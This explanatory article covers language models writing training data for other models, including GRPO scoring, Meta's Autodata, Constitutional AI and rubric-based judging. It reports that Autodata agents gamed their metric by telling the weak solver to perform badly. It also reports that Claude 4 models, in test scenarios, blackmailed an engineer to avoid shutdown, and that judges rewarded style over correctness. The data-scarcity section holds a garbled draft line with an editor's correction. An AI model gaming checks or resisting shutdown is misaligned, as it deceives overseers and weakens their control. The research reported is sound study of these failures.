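# Language models that generate training data for language models, and the feedback loop of AI improving AI

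## How language models are trained, and why models now write the data

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. It starts as a neural network with random parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Developers train it by adjusting these numbers until it produces the kind of text they want. People wrote nearly all of the early training material, but language models now write a growing share of training material, including questions, worked solutions, grades and rewritten documents. Researchers call this model-written material synthetic data.

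A better model can write better training data, which helps train a better successor. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems would build better AI systems, which would then be better at building their own successors. How far this loop can go depends on what a model can learn from text written by another model or by itself.

### The stages of training

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, is one of the few developers that publish all their training data. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how much data was used at each stage of training a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

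The first stage is pretraining. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The text supplies the answers, so nobody has to label it, and this stage can use enormous amounts of it. Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and similar material. The team then trained it on another 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen material, heavy in mathematics, code and question-answering, in a step called midtraining. That was under 2% of the total, yet it raised the smaller model's average on a set of mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8.

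A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is meant to change that. The usual first step is fine-tuning on prompts paired with answers that developers want the model to imitate. The model still learns by predicting the next token, now in those answers. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set has about 2.27 million examples with reasoning traces, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. Other models wrote those traces, mainly Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. The model that writes the data is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student.

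Developers now routinely use models to write training data. For the fine-tuning stage in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, the developers mainly used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 to write both the tasks and the solutions. The fine-tuning mix in *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, has 9.01 million samples. Some developers then train the model to favour better answers over worse ones. Olmo 3 was trained this way on 200,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer.

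Reinforcement learning uses prompts and a way to score the model's responses, so it doesn't need example answers to imitate. Olmo 3 used about 105,000 prompts. When an exact check exists, a verifier scores the response by comparing the final answer with a known one for mathematics, or by running tests for code. Open-ended conversation has no exact check, so a judge model (here Qwen3 32B, also from Alibaba) reads the reply and scores it between 0 and 1. Some developers also give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria.

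Training the first version of the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, with 47 days spent on pretraining and the steps attached to it and 9 on post-training. The division into stages is partly a convention. *It's All Training* (2026), for example, presents a fully synthetic corpus that covers the whole curriculum in a single stage.

### How reinforcement learning scores an attempt

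Much current reinforcement learning uses a rule with the name Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and DeepSeek used it to train R1, according to *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025). An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, the critic, to predict how well the model will do, and compares the actual reward with the prediction. GRPO does without the critic. The model makes a group of attempts at the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the yardstick:

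advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for each correct attempt and 0.0625 for each wrong one, which add up to 1.5. Dividing by the number of attempts, as in the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), gives a variance of 0.1875 and a standard deviation of 0.433. A correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The algorithm makes the tokens of the two correct attempts more probable and those of the six wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages and within a limit on how far one update may go.

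| Correct attempts out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

If the model always solves a prompt, or never does, every attempt's reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *RePO* (2025) lists this among GRPO's limitations.

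More prompts become too easy as training goes on. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong found that the share of prompts their model solved every time kept growing, which left fewer useful ones in each batch. They responded by sampling extra prompts and keeping only those the model solved on some attempts but not others. Adding this step to their other changes raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 42% to 50%. The Olmo 3 team did some of the filtering in advance for its smaller model, sampling eight attempts per prompt and removing every prompt with six or more correct (a success rate above 62.5%).

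That team also stopped dividing by the standard deviation. As the table shows, a lone success in eight attempts counts for 2.65, while a success in an evenly split group counts for 1.00, so the division gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. Without the division, successes in the worked example get +0.75 and failures get −0.25.

All these attempts are training data written by a model, and generating them takes a lot of computing. Olmo 3's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and for the larger model, Ettinger and colleagues used about five times as much computing to generate attempts as to train the model on them.

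### Why developers turned to model-written data

The simplest reason to use models to write training data is that it saves money. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) cites an early comparison on the easy task of labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Human labelling of 3,000 sentences cost $221 to $300 and took about 1,000 minutes. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, produced the same number of examples for $14.37 in 46 minutes. But a classifier trained on 6,000 of GPT-3's examples reached only 76% accuracy, compared with 88% for one trained on the 3,000 human-labelled sentences. Models have improved greatly since GPT-3, and the saving is probably larger for expert work, where one good worked solution can take a specialist hours.

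Another reason is that good public text is limited. *Will we run out of data?*, a June 2024 paper by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, is still the latest full estimate. It puts the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. (A token is roughly 0.8 of an English word.) Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. The date depends on how developers train their models. Many train a small model on far more text than its size calls for, because a small model is cheaper to run, and with enough of this the stock would have run out by 2025.

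I would not lean too hard on scarcity would be the wrong reading of these numbers, but they need some care.

[Correction: the one-sentence paragraph just above is a garbled draft line and should be deleted. The section continues here.]

In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. It revised that estimate after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages work as well as curated collections and that training a model on the same text several times can help. Published training runs also use far less text than the estimated supply. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B* (2026), a model card from August, gives over 20 trillion, about a fifteenth of the central estimate. Both mixes already include synthetic data, which these developers probably used for the kind of text it provided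 rather than the quantity.

Questions written by people also become too easy as models improve. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that human feedback may become less informative as a model approaches human ability. In GRPO, for example, a model may answer a question correctly in four of eight attempts, while its successor answers correctly in all eight and so learns nothing from it. A person or a model then has to write a harder question.

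### Where new signal can come from

Why should training a model on its own samples help, if they contain only what its parameters already encode?

Information theory has a formal version of this worry, the data processing inequality: no computation on data can add information about the source of the data. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to a model that trains only on its own output. Let X stand for the truth about a task (what makes an answer right), Zₜ for the model after round t, and I(X; Zₜ) for the information the model carries about X. Then

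I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ)

At best, the model does not improve. In practice, it tends to lose some variety and accuracy each round, and the accumulated loss over generations is called model collapse. Li and colleagues found a related failure when they repeatedly trained a judge model on its own earlier verdicts. Although the answers it judged stayed the same, it accepted fewer of them each round and ended up rejecting nearly all of them.

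The bound loosens once an outside signal S enters the loop:

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ)

The last term is what S adds to what the model already has. It has four plausible sources: a stronger teacher, outside documents, extra computation during generation, and a check that discards bad output.

A model can learn from the answers of a higher-scoring model, but those answers do not always improve it. The Olmo 3 team took a fine-tuned development model with an average score of 70.3 and trained it further on answers from Qwen3 32B, which scored 83.2. The development model's average fell to 64.5. The team suspects that these answers were weaker than the ones it had already learned from. The answers did help when the team instead paired each one with a poor answer from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B and trained the development model to prefer the better of the two, which raised its average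 to 72.9.

When a model writes training data from outside documents, the facts come from the documents and the model mostly changes their form. The corpus in *It's All Training* was built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Olmo 3's developers wanted to teach it to read long papers but had no model suited to reading long texts that could write the exercises. They used an ordinary program to cut each paper into sections, pick out important terms and collect short snippets around them. An older model then turned these into exercises without having to read the whole paper. Some exercises involved counting how often a word occurred in a section.

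Extra computation is the contested source, since the inequality seems to rule it out. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) answer that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. They point to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached superhuman strength using only the rules and its own games. The rules already determine the best moves, so by the classical measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing, which is plainly wrong. Their alternative measure, epiplexity, counts the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract, and computation can increase that amount. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives a simpler example, in which decrypting a message adds no information in the classical sense but makes the message readable.

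The sceptical paper *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) accepts that computation can make existing information accessible, but denies that it can create information about the outside world from nothing. Both points seem right. A model that works through a problem at length and then trains on the result may learn to reach such answers faster. That should help in mathematics, code and games, where answers follow from known premises, but it cannot reveal the outcome of an experiment nobody has run.

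Checking a model's attempts adds information the model lacked about which ones were good. In the worked example, where a quarter of attempts succeed, each pass-or-fail result provides about 0.81 bits of information. If the model always or never solves a prompt, the result provides none, which matches the zero advantage under GRPO. Rejection sampling uses these results to decide which attempts to keep. For part of its programming data, the Olmo 3 team generated up to 16 answers per prompt with QwQ-32B and kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts, by making them less likely.

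The check can be noisy and still work, because random errors largely cancel. When Li and colleagues had a judge model score 1,000 responses 16 times each, its verdicts agreed on every criterion for only 24% of the responses, yet training with that judge succeeded. Consistent errors do not cancel, as another of their experiments showed. The correct solutions all came from one family of models, which wrote at length, and the incorrect ones came from a terser family. The judge being trained learned to recognise length and style instead of correctness, while its written reasoning still looked like careful mathematics. Balancing the sources fixed the problem. Li and colleagues conclude that the ability to verify is the bottleneck for synthetic data, and that progress comes fastest in mathematics, code and formal reasoning, where reliable checks are easiest to build.

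## Meta's Autodata: an AI agent writes the training questions

Autodata, a system from researchers at Meta, has an AI agent write questions that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model being trained. The agent writes a question, tests it on a weaker and a stronger model, and keeps writing new ones until the difficulty is right. Autodata grew out of a simpler method in which developers show a model a few questions and ask for more.

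### Asking a model for more questions

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates wrote, each with an instruction and one worked example. They showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, six written by people and two from its own earlier output, and had it continue the list. GPT-3 then wrote an answer for each new instruction, along with an input if the task needed one. A program removed malformed examples and instructions worded too much like existing ones. This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. Generating them cost about $600, and fine-tuning GPT-3 on them cost another $338.

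On 119 unfamiliar tasks, fine-tuning raised GPT-3's score (a measure of word overlap with reference answers) from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained on human-written answers and private user data, scored 40.8. GPT-3 had generated its own training data, and when one of the researchers checked 200 examples, 92% of the instructions described a valid task but only 54% of the examples were right in every part. Fine-tuning probably worked despite these errors because GPT-3 already had much of the knowledge and mainly had to learn what an answer looks like. Before fine-tuning, it usually produced irrelevant or repetitive text and continued past the point where an answer should end. On a separate set of practical requests, the gains nearly levelled off after about 16,000 instructions. Replacing GPT-3's answers with those of a newer InstructGPT model then improved the result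 by 10%, so at that point better answers helped more than extra questions.

Three months later, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford, 2023) used the same 175 tasks with a stronger teacher, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which wrote 52,000 instructions and answers for under $500. Fine-tuning Meta's small LLaMA 7B model on this data took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips and cost under $100. In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and its teacher 89 times. The project's five student authors did the judging, and the test covered requests such as emails and social media posts, so the near-tie is weak evidence about knowledge or reasoning. Alpaca had picked up the teacher's style, including its short answers, but it seemed prone to inventing facts even compared with the teacher. For example, it wrongly gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

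Later work did without the seed tasks. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 chat models only the marker that opens a user's turn. Chat models continue text like any other language model, so they wrote questions that a user might have typed. The researchers then fed each question back to the model to get an answer. They collected 4 million question-answer pairs, at $0.12 per 1,000 from the 8-billion-parameter model and $1.10 per 1,000 from the 70-billion-parameter one.

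They fine-tuned the pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 300,000 of these pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of user requests, the resulting Magpie model won 25.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo after a correction for length. Meta's own chat version, trained on more than 10 million examples, won 22.9%. But on grade-school mathematics, the Magpie model scored 47.9%, while Meta's scored 71.7%. More than half of the generated questions were requests for information, and few required reasoning. When Xu and colleagues added 150,000 questions on mathematics, code and reasoning, the mathematics score rose to 63.1%.

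By 2024, questions cost almost nothing to generate, but developers got whatever kind the model tended to write. Another team at Meta (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) tried to improve them by having the model think first. In their method, *CoT-Self-Instruct*, a model studied two example questions, wrote a new one of comparable difficulty and worked out the answer step by step. It then answered the new question several more times, and the team kept the question only if the most common answer matched its first answer. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 unfiltered questions averaged 53.0% on four mathematics and science tests, compared with 42.7% for one trained on ordinary Self-Instruct questions. Filtering cut the set to 2,926 questions and raised the average to 57.2%.

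This filter discards a question whenever the answers disagree, whether the original answer is wrong or the question is just hard. Removing questions of the wrong difficulty also doesn't produce new ones of the right difficulty.

### How Autodata writes a question

*Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a general design for an agent that does the work of a data scientist, and tests one version called Agentic Self-Instruct. The agent first wrote open-ended questions about computer science research. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, coordinated the process, wrote the questions (as the "challenger") and judged the answers. The weak solver was Qwen3.5-4B, which was also the student. The strong solver was Qwen3.5-397B, from the same Alibaba family, with about 100 times as many parameters.

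1. The challenger reads a research paper and writes a short context, a question, a reference answer and a rubric, usually with 10 to 15 weighted criteria.
2. A checking model rejects the question if the context gives the answer away, if the question tests recall instead of reasoning, or if the rubric is faulty.
3. The weak solver answers three times, and the judge scores each answer against the rubric. If the scores are too high, the round ends here, which saves the cost of running the strong solver.
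4. The strong solver answers three times, and the judge scores those answers too.
5. The agent accepts the question if the strong solver averages at least 0.65, the weak solver averages below 0.5, and the gap between them is at least 20 points (0.20).
6. Otherwise, the coordinator tells the challenger which questions were too easy, which ones the strong solver also failed and which ones the checking model rejected. The challenger then writes an entirely new question from a different angle.

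When the weak solver scores low on a question, the student has something to learn from it. A high score from the strong solver is evidence that the question has a findable answer and that the rubric is fair. The student never trains on the strong solver's answers, so this is not distillation in the usual sense. The challenger's parameters stay fixed, whereas some self-play systems train the model that writes the questions by rewarding it for difficult ones.

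In an example run from Meta's *Autodata* blog post, which preceded the paper, the agent rejected five questions about a paper before accepting the sixth. The weak solver averaged 48% on that question and the strong solver 93%.

Accepted questions took 6.59 rounds on average. Of the 880 failed rounds that Kulikov and colleagues examined, 80% failed because the question was too easy and 13% because even the strong solver could not answer it reliably. The agent usually started by asking for a high-level summary of the paper. In later attempts, it asked about particular steps in an algorithm or what happened when the researchers removed one component. The agent produced 2,800 accepted questions from over 10,000 papers, and a final quality check cut these to 1,300.

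### Too easy in computer science, too hard in law

For comparison, the team generated questions from the same documents with CoT-Self-Instruct, which does not test them on solvers. CoT-Self-Instruct is the "plain prompting" in the table.

| | Computer science, plain prompting | Computer science, Autodata | Law, plain prompting | Law, Autodata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak solver's average score | 0.677 | 0.458 | 0.159 | 0.283 |
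| Strong solver's average score | 0.696 | 0.772 | 0.717 | 0.698 |
| Gap | 0.019 | 0.314 | 0.558 | 0.415 |
| Average rounds | 1 | 6.59 | 1 | 4.98 |
| Question length (characters) | 723 | 619 | 1,569 | 900 |

In computer science, the strong solver, 100 times larger than the weak one, had almost no advantage on questions produced by plain prompting. On Autodata's questions, the weak solver scored 22 points lower and the strong solver 8 points higher, so the questions were not simply harder for everyone. The untrained 4B model also averaged only 0.366 on 100 accepted questions that the team held back for testing, so the difficulty was not just bad luck in the three attempts per question.

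The legal questions had the opposite problem, because plain prompting often made them too hard. The weak solver often scored zero on four or five of its five attempts, which leaves almost no training signal for GRPO. To write these questions, the agent starts from a court opinion or another public legal document. One model extracts the facts and rulings, and the challenger then invents a new client whose case depends on the same legal principle.

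The acceptance rule from computer science would have accepted most of these questions, because the gap was already 0.56. The team replaced it with a judge model that reads the scores of all five weak and three strong attempts and decides whether the question would be useful for training. If not, it advises the challenger. For example, if the weak solver keeps repeating the same boilerplate, the judge may suggest a question that requires applying the ruling step by step.

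After this process the gap was smaller, but the standard deviation of the weak solver's scores on a given question rose from 7.9 to 12.6 points. The judge rated 52% of the accepted questions as highly suitable for GRPO, compared with 4.8% of the plain ones, but this comparison is partly circular because the same judge decided which questions to accept. The wider spread of scores is better evidence, because GRPO depends on it directly.

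### What the student learned

The team then trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on equal numbers of plain and Autodata questions.

| Test | Before training | Plain prompting | Autodata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, plain questions | 0.630 | 0.727 | 0.774 |
| Computer science, Autodata questions | 0.366 | 0.500 | 0.632 |
| PRBench-Legal, graded by Kimi K2.6 | 0.245 | 0.343 | 0.393 |
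| PRBench-Legal, graded by GPT-5 | 0.280 | 0.377 | 0.441 |
| Principia benchmark (science) | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.5% |

The largest difference was on the harder computer science test, where the Autodata student scored 0.632 and the other student scored 0.500. The Autodata student also did better on the plain questions, the kind the other student had trained on, so it had not just learned the quirks of Autodata's questions. But Kimi K2.6 wrote the questions and rubrics for both tests, supplied the rewards during training and graded the final answers. A student that learned to write in a way Kimi tends to score highly would improve on both tests without reasoning any better.

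The legal results are stronger evidence because PRBench-Legal is an outside benchmark of 500 prompts with expert rubrics, and the ranking did not change when the team had GPT-5 regrade the answers. Under GPT-5's grading, the 4B student scored 0.441 and the 397B model, which had no training for the task, scored 0.404. The fairer comparison is with the student trained on plain questions, which scored 0.377.

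Some of that advantage may come from the questions being similar to the test. The agents' instructions named PRBench as the target, described the kind of queries it contains and included both solvers' scores on it. The judge's advice also made the questions shorter, and so more like the benchmark's prompts.

The gain was much smaller in science, where the questions have exact answers such as formulas. The agent accepted a question if the weak solver got at most one of four attempts right and the strong solver got at least three. Training on 9,000 such questions raised the score on the Principia benchmark, 2,113 problems from existing mathematics and physics tests, by 1.04 percentage points, compared with 0.67 for plain questions. The student became a little more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but the share it solved at least once in eight attempts rose by only 0.37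 points, slightly less than with plain questions.

Even this gain probably came partly from the student reasoning more briefly and so finishing more of its answers, which is useful in practice but different from reasoning better. Before training, 17% of its answers on the benchmark hit the limit of 65,536 tokens and were cut off. After training on Autodata questions, fewer than 2% were. On held-out Autodata questions, 55% of the answers that went from wrong to right had previously been cut off.

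All these comparisons match the number of questions, not the computing used to write them. Autodata needs several rounds for each accepted question and gets nothing from many documents, so the same computing could produce many more plain questions. It is unclear whether those would close the gap. In the science experiment, training on both sets together (18,000 questions) raised the benchmark score by 0.74 points, about 0.3 less than training on the Autodata questions alone. This is some evidence against simply adding more plain questions, although the difference is small.

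### The same idea with exact checks

In *CalibForge*, a separate team, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), tested difficulty tuning without a judge model. Their agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote command-line tasks, along with the software environment and the tests that decide whether a solver has succeeded. In one version, it kept a task only if V4-Pro passed and the weaker V4-Flash failed. All the tasks had already passed basic checks, and the agent had solved each one itself, but only 19% met this condition at the first trial. Usually both solvers passed. After up to 50 rounds of revision, the agent kept 96% of the tasks.

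That last figure probably overstates how many tasks really separate the two solvers, because each solver makes only one attempt per round. If both solvers succeeded half the time, the strong one would pass while the weak one failed in a quarter of rounds by chance, and there would be a 76% chance of this happening at least once in five rounds. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that results may vary across repeated attempts.

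Their training results don't depend on that figure. They built four sets of 1,300 tasks from the same starting material, collected V4-Pro's successful solutions and fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the model scored:

- 17.6% when the agent had no feedback from separate solvers
- 24.0% when it saw one solver's attempts but had no target to aim for
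- 29.2% when it had to find tasks on which three different solvers disagreed
- 30.7% when it had to find tasks that the strong solver passed and the weak one failed

The standard errors were between 1 and 2.3 points. About half of the improvement from the lowest score to the highest came from feedback alone, and the rest came with a specific difficulty target. This experiment supports Autodata's central idea better than the computer science experiment does, because running the tests determines whether an answer is right.

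### An agent that rewrites the agent's instructions

Kulikov and colleagues also automated improvements to Autodata itself. An outer loop keeps a pool of versions of the agent's instructions and repeatedly picks one to modify, favouring those with high scores. A version with 79.6% acceptance is nearly six times as likely to be picked as one with 62.1%. Kimi K2.6 runs the chosen version on a few papers, reads the transcripts and diagnoses what went wrong. A coding agent, also running on Kimi, edits the instructions accordingly. The new version joins the pool only if it scores higher than the version it was based on, using papers set aside for validation.

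After 233 iterations, the share of questions that met the acceptance rule rose from 62.1% to 79.6%. This rule was looser than the one above, since the weak solver could score up to 65% and the strong one needed only 60%. The looser rule probably explains much of the gap between even the starting rate and that of the main run, where about 28% of papers yielded an accepted question.

Some of the edits were discoveries about how to write questions. One told the challenger to discard any question that a solver could answer without having read the paper. Another removed several criteria, required by the original instructions, that took points off for specific errors, because they lowered the strong solver's score without separating the two solvers any better. Other edits were closer to debugging. For instance, the challenger in earlier versions had sometimes written a weight as the text "+8" instead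 of the number 8, which made the evaluation fail.

This is a small step towards recursive self-improvement, since an AI system improved a process that produces training data for AI. However, the underlying model did not change, and the reported gain is in the acceptance rate, not in the performance of a student model trained on the new questions. The outer loop also used the same 25 validation papers for every selection, so the final acceptance rate may be somewhat too high.

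Optimizing for a gap between two solvers can also encourage cheating. Kulikov and colleagues caught agents changing the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak, which widens the gap without improving the question. They restricted what the agents could do, but describe the problem as only partly solved. Some of the computer science questions also relied too heavily on particular experimental results from the paper, which makes a question hard without teaching reasoning that carries over to other problems.

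In all three subjects, Autodata relied on a strong solver far larger than the student. A developer training its best model has no stronger one to use as the solver. Kulikov and colleagues suggest using the same model in both roles and giving the strong version more computing time or extra information, but they did not test this. The student did overtake the strong solver on a narrow legal task, but its rewards came from Kimi K2.6, which is also far larger than the student.

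## Anthropic's constitution: a model writes, corrects and ranks its own answers

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. In this method, a model produces training data by correcting and comparing its own answers using a short list of written principles, called the constitution. Anthropic wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without having people label harmful answers.

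The usual method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Workers compare pairs of answers, a preference model learns from these comparisons to score any answer, and the score serves as the reward. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) write in *Constitutional AI* that this typically takes at least tens of thousands of human labels. They kept the human comparisons for helpfulness but had a model make the comparisons about harm.

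### One question, two stages

The first stage began with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, so it often went along with harmful requests. One prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.

1. The model agrees and recommends an app called VeryEasyHack, which it has made up.
2. A prewritten instruction asks the model to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It replies that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
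3. Another instruction asks it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises strongly against the idea and warns of legal trouble.
4. The researchers pair the original question with the rewritten answer, leave out everything in between, and fine-tune a pretrained model on the pair.

The model went through steps 2 and 3 four times for each prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and a model wrote the rest. To keep the fine-tuned model useful, the team also trained it on the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary requests.

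In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. Suppose that for the wifi question, answer A refuses and explains why, while answer B refuses but mentions that many people never change their router's default password. A separate feedback model receives the question, both answers and a principle, such as choosing the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. It then continues the text with "(A)" or "(B)". If it gives "(A)" a probability of 0.60 and "(B)" 0.15, these are rescaled to add up to 1, and the preference model trains on the resulting 0.8 and 0.2.

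The preference model learned from 182,831 comparisons of this kind and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then made the fine-tuned model more likely to write answers that the preference model scored highly.

Training on probabilities such as 0.8 and 0.2 worked much better than rounding them to 1 and 0, probably because the feedback model's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well. When the model reasoned step by step before choosing, the match broke down because it was almost always nearly certain. In these cases, Bai and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. Without the limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme answers.

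### What the 2022 experiment found

Crowdworkers conversed with two models at a time and chose the better answer to each message. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the 52-billion-parameter constitutional models less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm. The constitutional models were also almost never evasive, whereas Anthropic's earlier assistant often gave canned refusals.

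The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the workers judging the answers were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one. The rival model was trained on older labels from workers who had no such instruction and had probably rewarded evasion. The experiment is good evidence that a model's labels can replace human ones for this purpose, but weaker evidence that they are better.

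The model's written criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, asking directly for a rewrite without a criticism first worked almost as well. Each further rewrite raised the harmlessness score and lowered the helpfulness score. With too much reinforcement learning, the assistant became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative prompts.

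### How Anthropic and others use the idea now

Anthropic has since replaced its list of principles with a long document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), that describes how Claude should behave and why. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses this document to write several kinds of training data: material that teaches the constitution, conversations in which it might be relevant, answers that follow it, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic can use these to train future versions of Claude. The announcement gives no quantities.

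*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these datasets. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models had sometimes done seriously harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the new dataset, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and none of the conversations involved scenarios like those in the tests. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted each request from a section of the constitution, improved the draft and wrote an answer. It then reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section better.

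Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on just 3 million tokens of this material lowered its rate of harmful actions in three test scenarios from 22% to about 1%. Without the final rewrite, the rate was 19%. Skipping the step that improved the users' requests made little difference (2%, within the margin of error).

Filtering answers with a judge model helped much less. The team generated about 10,000 conversations that closely resembled the test scenarios and kept only those in which the assistant behaved well. Training on them lowered the rate only to 15%, and selecting answers with Anthropic's preference model was even less effective. When the team added an instruction that made the model reason about its values, then removed it before training, the rate fell to about 3%. Filtering can only keep answers that the model already tends to write, and it misses any trait that leaves no visible sign in the text.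 Rewriting can produce better answers. Sonnet 4 had no stronger teacher here, so the improvement must have come from the constitution, the researchers' instructions and the extra computation spent on rewriting.

Three scenarios are a narrow test, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Training on the advice dataset led to better behavior in unfamiliar situations, and a model trained on it also scored best on a broader automated assessment.

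Other developers have extended the second stage, in which a model judges answers. Much recent work gives each prompt its own rubric instead of applying the same principles to every prompt, as Anthropic did in 2022. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring used at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The judge marks each criterion as met or not. The reward is the combined weight of the desirable criteria the answer meets and the undesirable ones it avoids, divided by the total weight of all criteria. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for the right dose, 3 for advising a doctor's visit and 2 for avoiding false certainty. An answer that gives the right dose and avoids false certainty, but doesn't advise a doctor's visit, has a reward of (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

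### When a model can judge its own answers

A model that grades its own answers has no knowledge that it lacked when it wrote them. Checking can still be easier than answering. It is easier to see that a completed sudoku is right than to complete it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage with the generation-verification gap:

gap = average quality of the answers after the model filters them by its own scores − average quality before

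Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 40 are correct, and keeps those that it judges to be correct.

| | Judge right 80% of the time | Judge right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers kept (out of 40) | 32 | 20 |
| Wrong answers kept (out of 60) | 12 | 30 |
| Share of kept answers that are correct | 73% | 40% |
| Gap | +33 points | 0 |

The judge that is right 80% of the time keeps 44 answers, 12 of them wrong, but training on those 44 should still help. Training on the other judge's selection only teaches the model to do what it already does.

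Accuracy alone does not guarantee a gap. If 80 of the 100 answers were correct, a judge that accepted everything would be right 80% of the time and filter out nothing. Some real judges are nearly as lenient. Mahmoud and colleagues compared Qwen3-30B's verdicts on medical answers with those of three stronger models, and found that 37% of its verdicts wrongly credited a criterion and only 1% wrongly denied one.

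The model in the example could keep improving if it learned to match the filtered answers exactly and the judge stayed 80% accurate. Its share of correct answers would rise from 73% to 91% in the next round and 98% in the one after. This assumes that the judge makes fresh, random mistakes each round, but a wrong answer that passes once will probably pass again. In practice, when Song and colleagues repeated the process on grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models' answers also became less varied. The models were more likely to be right on a single attempt but less likely to produce a correct answer in any of many attempts, perhaps because they had rejected rare correct answers.

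### Where the gap vanished

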